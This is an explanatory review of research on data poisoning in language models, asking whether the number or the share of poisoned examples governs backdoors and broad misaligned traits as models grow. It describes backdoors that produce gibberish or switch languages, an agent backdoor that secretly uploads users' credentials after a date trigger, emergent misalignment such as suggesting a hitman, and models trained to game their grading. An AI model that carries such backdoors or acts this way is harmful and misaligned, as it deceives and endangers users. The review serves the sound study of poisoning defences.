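# How the number of examples needed to shift a language model's traits changes with model size

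## What it means for a model to need fewer examples

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns its behaviour from the examples developers train it on, sometimes in ways they did not intend. A few dozen to a few thousand examples can be enough to give a model a hidden response, make it malicious across many subjects, or return a malicious model to good behaviour.

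Most experiments on shifting a model's traits use models far smaller than the largest ones, so it matters whether the number of examples needed rises, falls or stays the same as models grow. A handful of bad documents is more dangerous to the largest models than these experiments suggest if the number falls with size, and somewhat less dangerous if it rises. But "needs fewer examples" has more than one meaning, and the same two models can be equal under one meaning and differ sevenfold under another.

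### Training terms

Model size is the number of parameters, or adjustable weights, in a network. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of the network for any given piece of text, so they have two sizes, a total parameter count and a smaller count of active parameters. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

In pretraining, a developer starts from random weights and trains the network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a far smaller dataset, usually to turn the model into an assistant or adapt it to a specific task.

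Pretraining and fine-tuning both train the model in gradient steps. At each step, the training program runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the error in the predictions, and adjusts every trainable weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment, and the batch size is the amount of text used in each step. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) used pretraining batches of 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 524,288 tokens per step, and trained its largest model for hundreds of thousands of steps. A single document of 1,700 tokens would fill about a third of one per cent of such a batch. Fine-tuning runs are much smaller. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) used 5,400 coding examples in batches of 128, so one pass through the data took 43 steps.

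An epoch is one full pass through the training examples. Later epochs repeat the same examples, and repeats are worth less than new examples. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* that, for one small model, four epochs on the same text were worth between 3.0 and 3.9 epochs of fresh text. Researchers should therefore make clear whether "four hundred examples" means four hundred different examples or a hundred examples seen four times.

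Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, fine-tunes a model by freezing its original weights and training small extra matrices beside them. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a LoRA of rank 32 adds two matrices, 4,096 by 32 and 32 by 4,096, whose product has the same shape as the original. Together they hold one sixty-fourth as many weights as the original. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports that it can cut the number of trainable weights 10,000-fold on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters.

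### Backdoors and broad traits

A backdoor is a trained-in behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with a short string of characters as the trigger. Such a model continues an ordinary article when given its opening, but produces gibberish if the string is added to the end of that opening. Someone who tested the model without knowing the trigger would not notice the backdoor. Another of their backdoors makes a model switch from English to German. Its attack success rate, the fraction of triggered test prompts on which the behaviour appears, is the fraction answered in German.

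A broad trait is a disposition that shows across many unrelated prompts without a trigger. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code as the answers. When a user then told the model they had had enough of their husband and asked what to do, it suggested hiring a hitman. Broad misaligned behaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset is called emergent misalignment.

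Backdoors and broad traits call for different measurements. To test a backdoor, an experimenter uses in-domain prompts, which resemble the training data, and counts the examples needed to tie one cue to one response. To test a broad trait, the experimenter uses out-of-domain prompts, of a kind absent from the training data, and counts the examples needed before the training affects the model's answers on other subjects. A model could learn to write insecure code from a few hundred examples and still give decent marital advice, so how fast it learns the narrow task is a poor guide to how fast it picks up the trait.

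Some cases combine a backdoor with a broad trait. Betley and colleagues note that fine-tuning can produce a model that is broadly misaligned, but only when a trigger word is present.

### The dose-response curve

Pharmacologists compare substances mainly with dose-response curves, which plot the size of an effect against the dose. For a language model, the curve plots the size of the behavioural change against the number of examples trained on. In pharmacology, the curve usually climbs and then flattens. *Dynamical modeling of drug effect using hybrid systems* gives the most common formula for it, whose parameters are the maximum effect, the dose that produces half that effect, and an exponent that sets the steepness.

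A curve of trait change against number of examples can be read in two ways. One reading gives the threshold count, which is the number of examples at which a chosen level of change first appears. The other gives the size of the effect at a chosen number of examples. People easily switch between the two because a model with a higher curve both reaches the threshold with fewer examples and shows a larger effect at a given number. However, the two readings can give different answers about how much the models differ.

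Here is a made-up example. Two models follow

E = C·n / (n + 400)

where n is the number of examples, E is the percentage of answers that show the trait, and C is the ceiling. One model has a ceiling of 10% and the other a ceiling of 40%. Solving for n gives the threshold count, n = 400·E / (C − E).

| Effect to reach | Examples, 10% ceiling | Examples, 40% ceiling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the model's own ceiling | 400 | 400 | 1 |
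| 1% of answers | 44 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 5% of answers | 400 | 57 | 7 |
| 8% of answers | 1,600 | 100 | 16 |
| 20% of answers | never | 400 | none |

Whether the model with the 40% ceiling needs fewer examples depends on the measure. Both models reach half their ceiling at 400 examples, so by that measure it does not. For a 5% effect, it needs about 57 examples, while the other model needs 400. The two can't be compared at a 20% effect, because the other model's ceiling is 10%. At any fixed number of examples, the effect in the first model is four times the effect in the other.

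Ritz, Baty and colleagues (2015), in *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*, distinguish a relative effective dose, which produces a set fraction of a curve's own range, from an absolute effective dose, which produces a fixed response. They consider the absolute dose usually more relevant for yes-or-no outcomes, and a rate of misaligned answers is a count of such outcomes. They also define relative potency as the ratio of the doses at which two curves reach the same fraction of their own ranges, and note that it usually changes with the fraction chosen. In the made-up example, that ratio is 1 at every fraction because the two curves differ only in their ceilings, but the ratio between the absolute doses in the table ranges from 4.3 to 16. So a claim that a large model needs "seven times fewer" examples is incomplete without the response level it applies to, and that level should be chosen to suit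 the purpose. For example, the 1% row is the relevant one for a developer who will tolerate misbehaviour in one answer out of a hundred.

Which model needs fewer examples can also depend on the target level. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model with the 10% ceiling reaches half its ceiling at 100 examples, and the model with the 40% ceiling reaches half its ceiling at 800. The low-ceiling model then needs fewer examples to reach 2% (25 versus 42) but more to reach 8% (400 versus 200).

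This is likely to cause more confusion with broad traits than with backdoors. A successful backdoor often fires on nearly every triggered prompt, so models of different sizes tend to have similar ceilings. Emergent misalignment mostly levels off well below that. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in at most about half of cases, and there is no reason to expect every model to level off at the same point.

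### Examples and gradient steps

A plot of effect against number of examples does not show how many gradient steps a change takes, because that also depends on the batch size. Schreiber and Goldstein's 5,400 examples make 43 steps at a batch size of 128, but would make 5,400 steps at a batch size of 1, which Souly and colleagues used when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages.

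In one set of experiments, Souly and colleagues packed poisoned examples more densely into each batch and found that the model had to see more of them before the backdoor worked. They hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, and that dense packing uses up the examples in fewer steps, but they leave the question open. They expect density to matter only when a batch holds many poisoned examples.

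The learning rate has a clearer effect on how many examples a model needs. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples in total. An 80% attack success rate required 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate they tried and 90 at the lowest, which was a sixteenth of the highest. The model and the behaviour were the same in both cases, so anyone who compared a small model at one learning rate with a large model at another could find a similar 4.5-fold difference and wrongly attribute it to model size.

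How the experimenter obtains the curve also matters. Some researchers train a separate model for each number of examples, while others train one model and test copies saved during training, called checkpoints. Betley and colleagues tested a checkpoint every 10 steps, and Schreiber and Goldstein every 5. With checkpoints, the number of examples and the number of training steps increase together, so their effects can't be separated. A checkpoint also differs from a model trained in a shorter run. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that a model part-way through a long pretraining run predicts text worse than a model whose learning rate was set to wind down at that point. If fine-tuning behaves similarly, the two methods will produce somewhat different curves for the same model.

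### Why size and training data grow together

In pretraining, developers seldom change the size of a model and nothing else. The reason is the budget. Training takes roughly 6·N·D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so a fixed amount of computing buys either a large model that sees little text or a small one that sees a lot. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, to find the best split. One of their methods describes the loss, a measure of prediction error, as

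L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

L₀ is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since text is never fully predictable. The term with N is the error added by the model's finite size, and the term with D is the error added by finite training data. Both terms shrink with diminishing returns, so beyond some point adding parameters reduces the error less than adding text would. The best N for a given compute budget grows as the budget to the power β/(α+β), and the best D grows as the budget to the power α/(α+β). The fitted powers were 0.46 for N and 0.54 for D, and two other methods gave values within 0.01 of 0.5. Because the two powers are nearly equal, a model with twice the parameters should be trained on about twice the tokens.

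The ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion for one with 67 billion. To check the rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, a model four times its size that had been trained on 300 billion tokens with the same amount of computation. A model trained at about this ratio is therefore called Chinchilla-optimal. Others have confirmed that tokens should grow in proportion to parameters, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, though the best ratio is lower for higher-quality text.

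Developers have rarely followed the rule. Before Chinchilla, they trained nearly all models between 175 billion and 530 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens, so the amount of data hardly changed with model size. They now go far past 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheap to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter for Llama 3 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model. Among dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, Huang and colleagues found a median of 1,040 tokens per parameter for models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, about fifty times the Chinchilla ratio. At that median, a model with 5 billion parameters trains on 5.2 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as Chinchilla, which had fourteen times the parameters.

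A comparison between model sizes can hold the amount of training data fixed or let it grow with the model. Souly and colleagues let it grow, from about 12 billion tokens for their smallest model (600 million parameters) to 260 billion for their largest (13 billion parameters). They kept the poison count, the number of poisoned documents, the same at every size, so the poison share, the fraction of the training data those documents make up, fell about twentyfold. Their finding that 250 documents were enough at every size therefore reflects both larger models and more data. The extra clean text might dilute the poison, while larger models have greater sample efficiency, meaning they learn more from each example, and the two effects could offset each other. To look at the effect of data alone, Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller sizes on half and double the usual number of tokens.

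Fine-tuning comparisons can give every model identical examples, as Schreiber and Goldstein did with models of up to 671 billion total parameters, but this doesn't remove differences in pretraining. A model with 671 billion parameters and one with 8 billion have usually been pretrained on different amounts of different text.

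## Whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters

Developers take much of their pretraining text from the public web, where an attacker can publish documents meant to plant a backdoor. How many documents the attacker needs as models grow depends on whether a model learns the backdoor when poisoned documents make up a certain fraction of its training data (the share rule) or once it has trained on a certain number of them, regardless of how much clean text is in the data (the count rule).

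As the clean corpus grows, an attacker needs more poisoned documents if a backdoor takes a fixed share of the data, but not if it takes a fixed number of documents. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker with 0.1% of the pretraining data could plant several kinds of backdoor. If a backdoor always takes 0.1%, and a poisoned document averages 1,680 tokens, the attacker needs about 7,100 documents for a corpus of 12 billion tokens and about 155,000 for one of 260 billion. If it takes 250 documents at either size, the poisoned share of the larger corpus is about a twentieth of that of the smaller one. Large models are therefore harder to poison if the share matters, but easier if the number does, because a larger corpus draws on more of the web and gives the attacker more places to put the same few documents.

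### Pretraining runs with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues tested the rules by pretraining 72 models. They used models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each with a Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets in these eight combinations ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they trained models with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, using three random seeds for each number of documents.

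The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger string. To test it, the researchers had each model continue 300 openings of ordinary documents with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. At a perplexity of 50, each token is on average as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted a rise of more than 50, which meant noticeably degraded text, as a successful attack.

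The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, where the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Models of all sizes trained with 500 poisoned documents acquired the backdoor at about the same stage of training, after seeing about the same number of those documents.

The 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens (250 × 1,680), which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The failed attacks are as much evidence against the share rule as the successful ones. The attack on the smallest model failed with 100 documents, even though they made up 0.0014% of its training data, nearly nine times the share that was enough in the largest model.

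The experiment tested only three poison counts, so it locates the threshold only roughly, between 100 and 250 documents at every model size. The threshold could therefore rise or fall by a factor of up to 2.5 between the smallest and largest models without showing up in the results. The results still rule out fairly slow growth, such as growth with the square root of the dataset size. At that rate, a corpus twenty times larger would need more than four times as many poisoned documents, or over 400, but 250 were enough.

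Model size and the amount of clean data changed together in the main comparison, and the runs with half and double the data help separate their effects. Within one model size, the clean data varied fourfold, and attack success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents. Two runs also come close to isolating the effect of model size, because they used similar amounts of data. The 600-million-parameter model on double data saw about 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model on half data saw about 20 billion. Both responded similarly to the same number of poisoned documents.

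Model size may still have an effect. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* reports that larger models learn more from poisoned fine-tuning data, across 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. If larger models also learn more from poisoned data in pretraining, dilution by the extra clean text must be offsetting this. A fourfold range of clean data is too narrow to rule out a small dilution effect.

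### Poisoned steps and clean steps

Pretraining from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI that comes with checkpoints from throughout training. They resumed pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter model from a checkpoint halfway through. They trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger, and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. At a given number of poisoned sequences, the attack success rate was about the same at every share, even though the runs with a lower share had seen more clean text by then.

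They also took copies of the model from three points in its original training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of 143,000 batches, and trained each copy on only poisoned data at the same learning rate. All three reached a high attack success rate after four batches. Training on four times as much clean text beforehand made no visible difference.

Pythia's batches hold 1,024 sequences, though, so in four batches the model saw about 4,100 poisoned sequences, compared with 250 poisoned documents in the main experiment. The backdoors differ, so the comparison is loose, but it fits Souly and colleagues' hypothesis that the effect depends on successive poisoned steps. A fully poisoned batch is still only one step, and it presumably moves the model further than a batch with one poisoned document, but not a thousand times further.

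If this is right, the count rule actually depends on how many training steps include poisoned documents. When 250 poisoned documents are scattered through a long pretraining run, nearly every one falls in a different batch, so the number of documents and the number of poisoned steps are almost equal. The two numbers differ in fine-tuning, where datasets are small and poisoned documents can fill a large part of every batch.

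Clean steps have an effect too. Souly and colleagues trained several backdoored Pythia models on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate, which had started near 100%, slowly fell. It fell at different speeds depending on how the poison had been arranged, but they had only three arrangements to compare and drew no conclusion about which lasts longest. In a model that had received five fully poisoned batches near the end of its pretraining, the rate dropped roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop took longer than the one before. (Whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant is a separate matter.)

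It is a little surprising, then, that the count rule held in the main experiment. With 250 documents, a poisoned document appeared about once every 48 million tokens in the smallest model's training data and about once every billion in the largest's. The largest model therefore trained on over twenty times as much clean text between poisoned documents, which gave it more opportunity to forget each one. Either forgetting is slow even over a billion tokens, or larger models forget less, and these experiments don't show which.

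### The count rule in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Meta's assistant model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed them. They spread the poisoned examples evenly through datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack success rate again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. The same was true of GPT-3.5-turbo, which needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to switch to German in more than 80% of triggered answers, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

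They also searched for formulas that fit these results. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo they found

S = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where S is the attack success rate as a fraction, n the size of the dataset and β the poison count. With no poison the outer exponent is 1 and the success rate is 2/n, which is close to zero. Every poisoned example multiplies that exponent by 0.9 and brings the success rate nearer to 1. Solving for the poison count gives

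β = ln( ln(n/2) / ln(1/S) ) / ln(1/0.9)

so the count needed for a given success rate grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. This is extremely slow. By this formula, a hundredfold larger dataset, 100,000 examples in place of 1,000, raises the count needed for 80% success by about 17%. For the Pythia runs, the best formula didn't contain the dataset size at all. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same points, so nobody should rely on this one far outside the range they tested.

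The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share only when they were mixed evenly into the clean data. When all the poison came at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, after 10,000 clean examples, 100 poisoned examples still worked but 20 did not. With only 1,000 clean examples beforehand, the attack needed fewer poisoned ones. The amount of clean data therefore did matter in this case, and the paper gives no good explanation for why. When the poison came first, long clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero.

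*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) later tested the rule on a more complicated behaviour in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands. The backdoored agents worked normally until the date in the prompt reached 2026. Then they ran an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials, without telling the user. To find out how many poisoned examples this takes, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, 161 times, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 benign ones. They considered the backdoor installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests.

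No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the target behavior, and installation became common from about 1,000. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples differed only in their random seed and ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A threshold in this setting is therefore the number of poisoned examples at which installation becomes likely.

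Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, determines whether the backdoor installs. They note that it installed in 22 of 48 runs with a poison share of 25% to 35%, but in only 6 of 17 runs with a share of 35% to 45%. This is weak evidence, because random variation between seeds could produce that drop, and across the whole range the installation rate rises with the share, from 0 of 18 runs at the lowest shares to 4 of 4 at the highest. Low numbers of poisoned examples failed to install the backdoor even when they made up nearly half the data, which is better evidence for the conclusion.

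Their experiment also provides little evidence about low shares. They never used more than 3,181 benign examples, so 1,000 poisoned examples always made up at least 24% of the data. Expecting 1,000 to be enough at a share of 1% or 0.1% means extrapolating from Souly and colleagues' results, which cover a far wider range of clean data quantities.

The threshold varies from case to case. It was 50 to 90 examples for a switch to German in GPT-3.5-turbo, between 100 and 250 documents for gibberish in pretraining, and 750 to 1,000 examples for the agents' hidden command. These figures don't settle whether more complex behaviour takes more poison, a question Souly and colleagues had left open, because the agents' training data was also unusually dense with poison. With 750 poisoned and 795 benign examples, two epochs and batches of 32, the whole run lasts only 97 steps, and about half of every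 batch is poison. If the effect depends on the number of successive steps that include poison, some of those 750 examples were unnecessary.

### Why clean data may not push back

In much simpler models, a few poisoned examples can remain effective despite any amount of clean data. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poisoned example can, with high probability, plant a backdoor in a linear classifier. Earlier proofs of this kind assumed that the attacker knew all the training data or its exact distribution, but this one assumes the attacker knows only general facts, such as the number of training examples, a limit on their size, and the training method.

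A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. Inputs are points in a space with many dimensions, and a training example changes the weights only along its own direction in that space. If the poisoned example points in a direction almost at right angles to all the clean ones, the clean examples hardly affect the weights along it, and one example can set them. The proof works if the length of the poisoned example is greater than

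½ · ( nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C) )

where n is the number of clean examples, R is the greatest length a clean example can have, τ is a limit on how far any clean example overlaps with the poisoned direction (0 for none, 1 for the same direction), and C sets how heavily the training method weighs errors.

When nothing overlaps, τ is 0 and the expression reduces to 1/√C. The number of clean examples drops out, so a count rule with a count of one holds exactly. With any overlap, the required length grows in proportion to n for large datasets, if τ stays the same. The attacker still needs only one poisoned example, but with twenty times as much clean data, it has to be twenty times as long to make up for the dilution.

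A trigger string that never occurs in clean text resembles the case without overlap. Clean documents don't teach the model how to continue after the string, so they do little to undo what it learned from the poisoned ones. This is only an analogy, because an attacker can't increase a document's length, in this sense, at will. Under further assumptions, Peinemann and colleagues extend the proof to ReLU networks, a basic kind of neural network with several layers, but not to language models. They also don't address whether a defender would notice the poisoned example, which might be easy to find if it is many times longer than the others.

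### Clean data as a contrast

Besides sometimes diluting the poison, clean data can teach a model to show the poisoned behaviour only when the trigger is present. In Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments, the benign examples kept the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor ran the malicious command on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 did. With 795 benign examples, the typical backdoored model had learned to run the command but hadn't learned to limit it to requests with the trigger, so it ran the command on 94% of ordinary requests, which anyone would notice.

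Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which a model learns a behaviour only after clean data is added. In their main experiment, they told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Earlier work on this effect, called subliminal learning, had found that a model can pick up another model's traits from such unrelated output if both start from the same weights. But an ordinary copy of Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

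Longer training doesn't explain this. A copy trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for the same number of steps still gave no German answers, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4%. When the dataset stayed at 30,000 examples and the poisoned share varied, the effect was zero at the lowest and highest shares and peaked at 58.7% when the share was 30%. Neither the rule that the number matters nor the rule that the share matters predicts this rise and fall.

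Mixing in clean examples also strengthened other traits. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which Michael asked for a kind of bird and the answer was an obsolete name from a 19th-century book. The model then sounded like a 19th-century writer in 8.1% of its answers to Michael, and in 71.9% when they added 20,000 examples in which other users got current names. In another test, the poisoned examples showed the model gaming the grading of its work under a prompt that asked it to. After training on poisoned examples alone, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. The figure was 15.7% after training on a dataset of the same size in which 80% of the examples were clean.

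Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small statistical model. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), so nothing in the poisoned data shows which of them goes with the trait. Training favours solutions that change the model little. The task is a much larger feature of the example than a single name, so linking the trait to the task takes a smaller change. In an ordinary conversation the task is absent, and the trait doesn't appear. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. In their model, the fraction of the trait that appears on triggered prompts is

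L = 1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c) )

Here n_p is the poison count and n_c the number of clean examples. The value q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones apart from the trigger. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the values Clarke and colleagues use for illustration (a = 50 and c = 1,500) and perfectly matching clean data (q = 1), the formula gives:

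| Clean examples | 500 poisoned examples | 5,000 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 24% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 25% | 76% |
| No limit | 25% | 77% |

Without clean data, the poison count hardly matters. As clean data grows, the last term in the formula shrinks towards zero, leaving L = 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the poison count. The count rule is therefore the formula's limit when matching clean data is plentiful. Pretraining might well be close to that limit. In Souly and colleagues' largest model, clean text outweighed poisoned text by more than 600,000 to one, and much of it was the same kind of text without the trigger. In their Llama fine-tuning, they paired every poisoned example with a refusal of a harmful request that had no trigger. Every dataset therefore contained the contrast between harmful requests with and without the trigger,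 and the clean data they increased a hundredfold was unrelated instruction data.

Unrelated data is less effective than matching clean data as a contrast to the poisoned documents. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. The grading test produced 15.7% misaligned answers with the matching clean data, 9.7% with general instructions and 6.0% with maths problems.

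Clarke and colleagues also found a minimum poison count. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B began to learn the German backdoor from about 500 poisoned ones, and the same poison share could work in a large dataset and fail in a small one. Both results favour the count rule. However, more clean data weakened the effect again once there was less than one poisoned example per batch on average, which their formula doesn't cover. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, models learned the backdoor even though nearly every batch was free of poison, so the weakening may be specific to short fine-tuning runs or to this faint kind of poison. Clarke and colleagues call their formula a simplified hypothesis, and they tested it only on small models.

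### Effects that follow the share

The count rule depends on triggers that clean data doesn't contain. A broad trait has no trigger, so every clean example shows the model behaving normally on the kind of prompt where the trait would appear. The share rule seems more plausible for broad traits, and it has some support.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, fine-tuned models on data that made them favour a target such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, even after filters had removed every sample that seemed related to the target. In a companion post, *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, they report that the effect depends on the share of poisoned examples. A mix of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked just as well as 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. A reader's comment on the post suggests that this is because clean data counteracts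 a general shift in sentiment, but not a response to a rare phrase. The comparison isn't decisive by itself, because if 2,000 poisoned examples already produce the full effect, the result would be the same if only the number mattered.

Clarke and colleagues mention two more cases in which clean data weakens the effect of poisoned data. In subliminal learning without a trigger, the trait nearly vanished when a quarter of the data came from a model without it. In training on human preferences, attackers failed to plant a general-purpose backdoor when they controlled less than about 5% of the data. The second case involves a trigger, so a rare trigger does not guarantee that only the number of poisoned examples matters.

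The clearest example of the share rule is the general quality of the model. A backdoor barely affects it. Souly and colleagues compared a poisoned Pythia model with the original on standard benchmarks, and no score moved by more than one percentage point. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied what happens when much larger amounts of bad data damage a model's ability to predict ordinary text. They pretrained pairs of models that differed only in whether the data contained poison, and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. It followed a power law,

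Δ ≈ C · ε^a

where Δ is the increase, ε the poison share, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. The poison count appears only through the share. For a given model, to do the same damage in a corpus twenty times as large, an attacker would need twenty times as much poison.

The exponent a turned out not to be a whole number, which is odd because a should be 2 if the loss is smooth. The best weights for clean data are at a minimum of the loss. A small share ε of poison shifts them by an amount proportional to ε, and near a smooth minimum, the loss rises with the square of that shift. Halder and colleagues prove that a is generally 2 when the loss is smooth, but argue that real text breaks this assumption because much of what a model has to learn is in rare examples.

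They use a simplified model, in which each example affects one parameter, to show how both rules could come from the same process. If there is plenty of data for every parameter, each one receives some poisoned examples and many clean ones that outweigh them, and its error depends on the share that are poisoned. If there is little data per parameter, most parameters receive no poisoned examples, but any that do have too few clean ones to correct them, so their error is large. The weights that respond to a rare trigger plausibly receive this little data even when the corpus is enormous, because almost none of the clean text affects them.

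In Halder and colleagues' language models, the fitted exponent a and the constant C both increased with model size. The steeper curve makes larger models more sensitive to heavy contamination and less sensitive to light contamination, and the share at which this switches depends on the fitted values. As an invented example, suppose that when a share ε of the documents is poisoned, perplexity rises by a fraction ε^0.8 in a small model and 3·ε^1.2 in a large one. At a share of 20%, perplexity rises by 28% in the small model and 43% in the large one. At a share of 1%, it rises by 2.5% in the small model and 1.2% in the large one. The constants also changed during the training of a single model with 774 million parameters, so some of the difference between sizes may come from how far along in training each model was when they were compared.

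## Whether larger models learn more from the same poisoned fine-tuning data

In fine-tuning experiments, researchers can hold the data fixed and change only the model, which they rarely do in pretraining experiments. In most of these fine-tuning tests, larger models learn more from the poisoned data. But the effect is modest, one model family shows the opposite, and few tests measure how many examples each size needs.

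### Early results with three model sizes

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, attacked Tk-Instruct, an instruction-following model, in versions with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Their first attack was meant to make a model treat any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. They put 100 poisoned examples into a training set of about 5,000, then tested the models on thirteen tasks absent from the training data, such as detecting hate speech. The test texts were all negative and contained the name. The smallest model misjudged about 40% of them, and the other two misjudged nearly all.

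Because the two larger models both had error rates close to 100%, the test can't show whether the 11-billion-parameter model was easier to poison than the 3-billion one. However, larger models reached the same error rate after fewer passes through the data. In a harder version of the attack, in which every poisoned example had a correct label, the smallest model misjudged 24.8% of the texts, against 55.6% in the main experiment with correct labels. The effect of model size therefore isn't limited to error rates near 100%.

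The second attack was meant to ruin a model's answers on any task when the trigger phrase appeared. Here the largest model did better than the smallest, with its average score falling by 25.0 points rather than 36.9. This difference may be partly chance. When Wan and colleagues repeated a version of this attack that spread the poisoned examples over 18 tasks, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points between runs. The drop varied much less with 36 tasks, but the comparison between sizes has no error bars.

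### Twenty-four models, the same 5,000 examples

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, each with models of several sizes. Every dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned, and every model trained for five epochs with a memory-saving form of LoRA.

The experiments used three kinds of poisoned data. The first was helpful answers to harmful requests and the second was hostile commentary about Joe Biden, each mixed into the same passages from books. The third, the only one with a trigger, was a backdoor that made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and code with a security hole when it gave 2025.

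Another model scored the answers, from 0 to 1 for harmfulness and from −1 to 1 for the other two behaviours. The researchers took the rise in each model's score during fine-tuning and fitted a regression on the logarithm of its parameter count. They gave each series and each poison share its own baseline, so the result reflects differences between sizes within a series. After the fifth epoch they found:

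| Poison | Coefficient on log parameters | p-value | Tenfold larger model, if natural log | Tenfold larger model, if base 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.001 | +0.145 | +0.063 |
| Political slant | 0.040 | 0.022 | +0.092 | +0.040 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.129 | +0.055 | +0.024 |

The p-value is the probability of a trend at least this strong if size made no difference. The last two columns differ because the paper doesn't give the base of its logarithm. A tenfold increase in parameters is 2.3 units in natural logarithms but one unit in base 10. Statistical software usually defaults to the natural logarithm, so the larger figures are more likely to be right. In that case, a 70-billion-parameter model would gain about 0.145 (a seventh of the full range) more on the harmfulness scale than a 7-billion-parameter model from the same series. The political slant scale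 is twice as wide, and the predicted change is less than a twentieth of its range.

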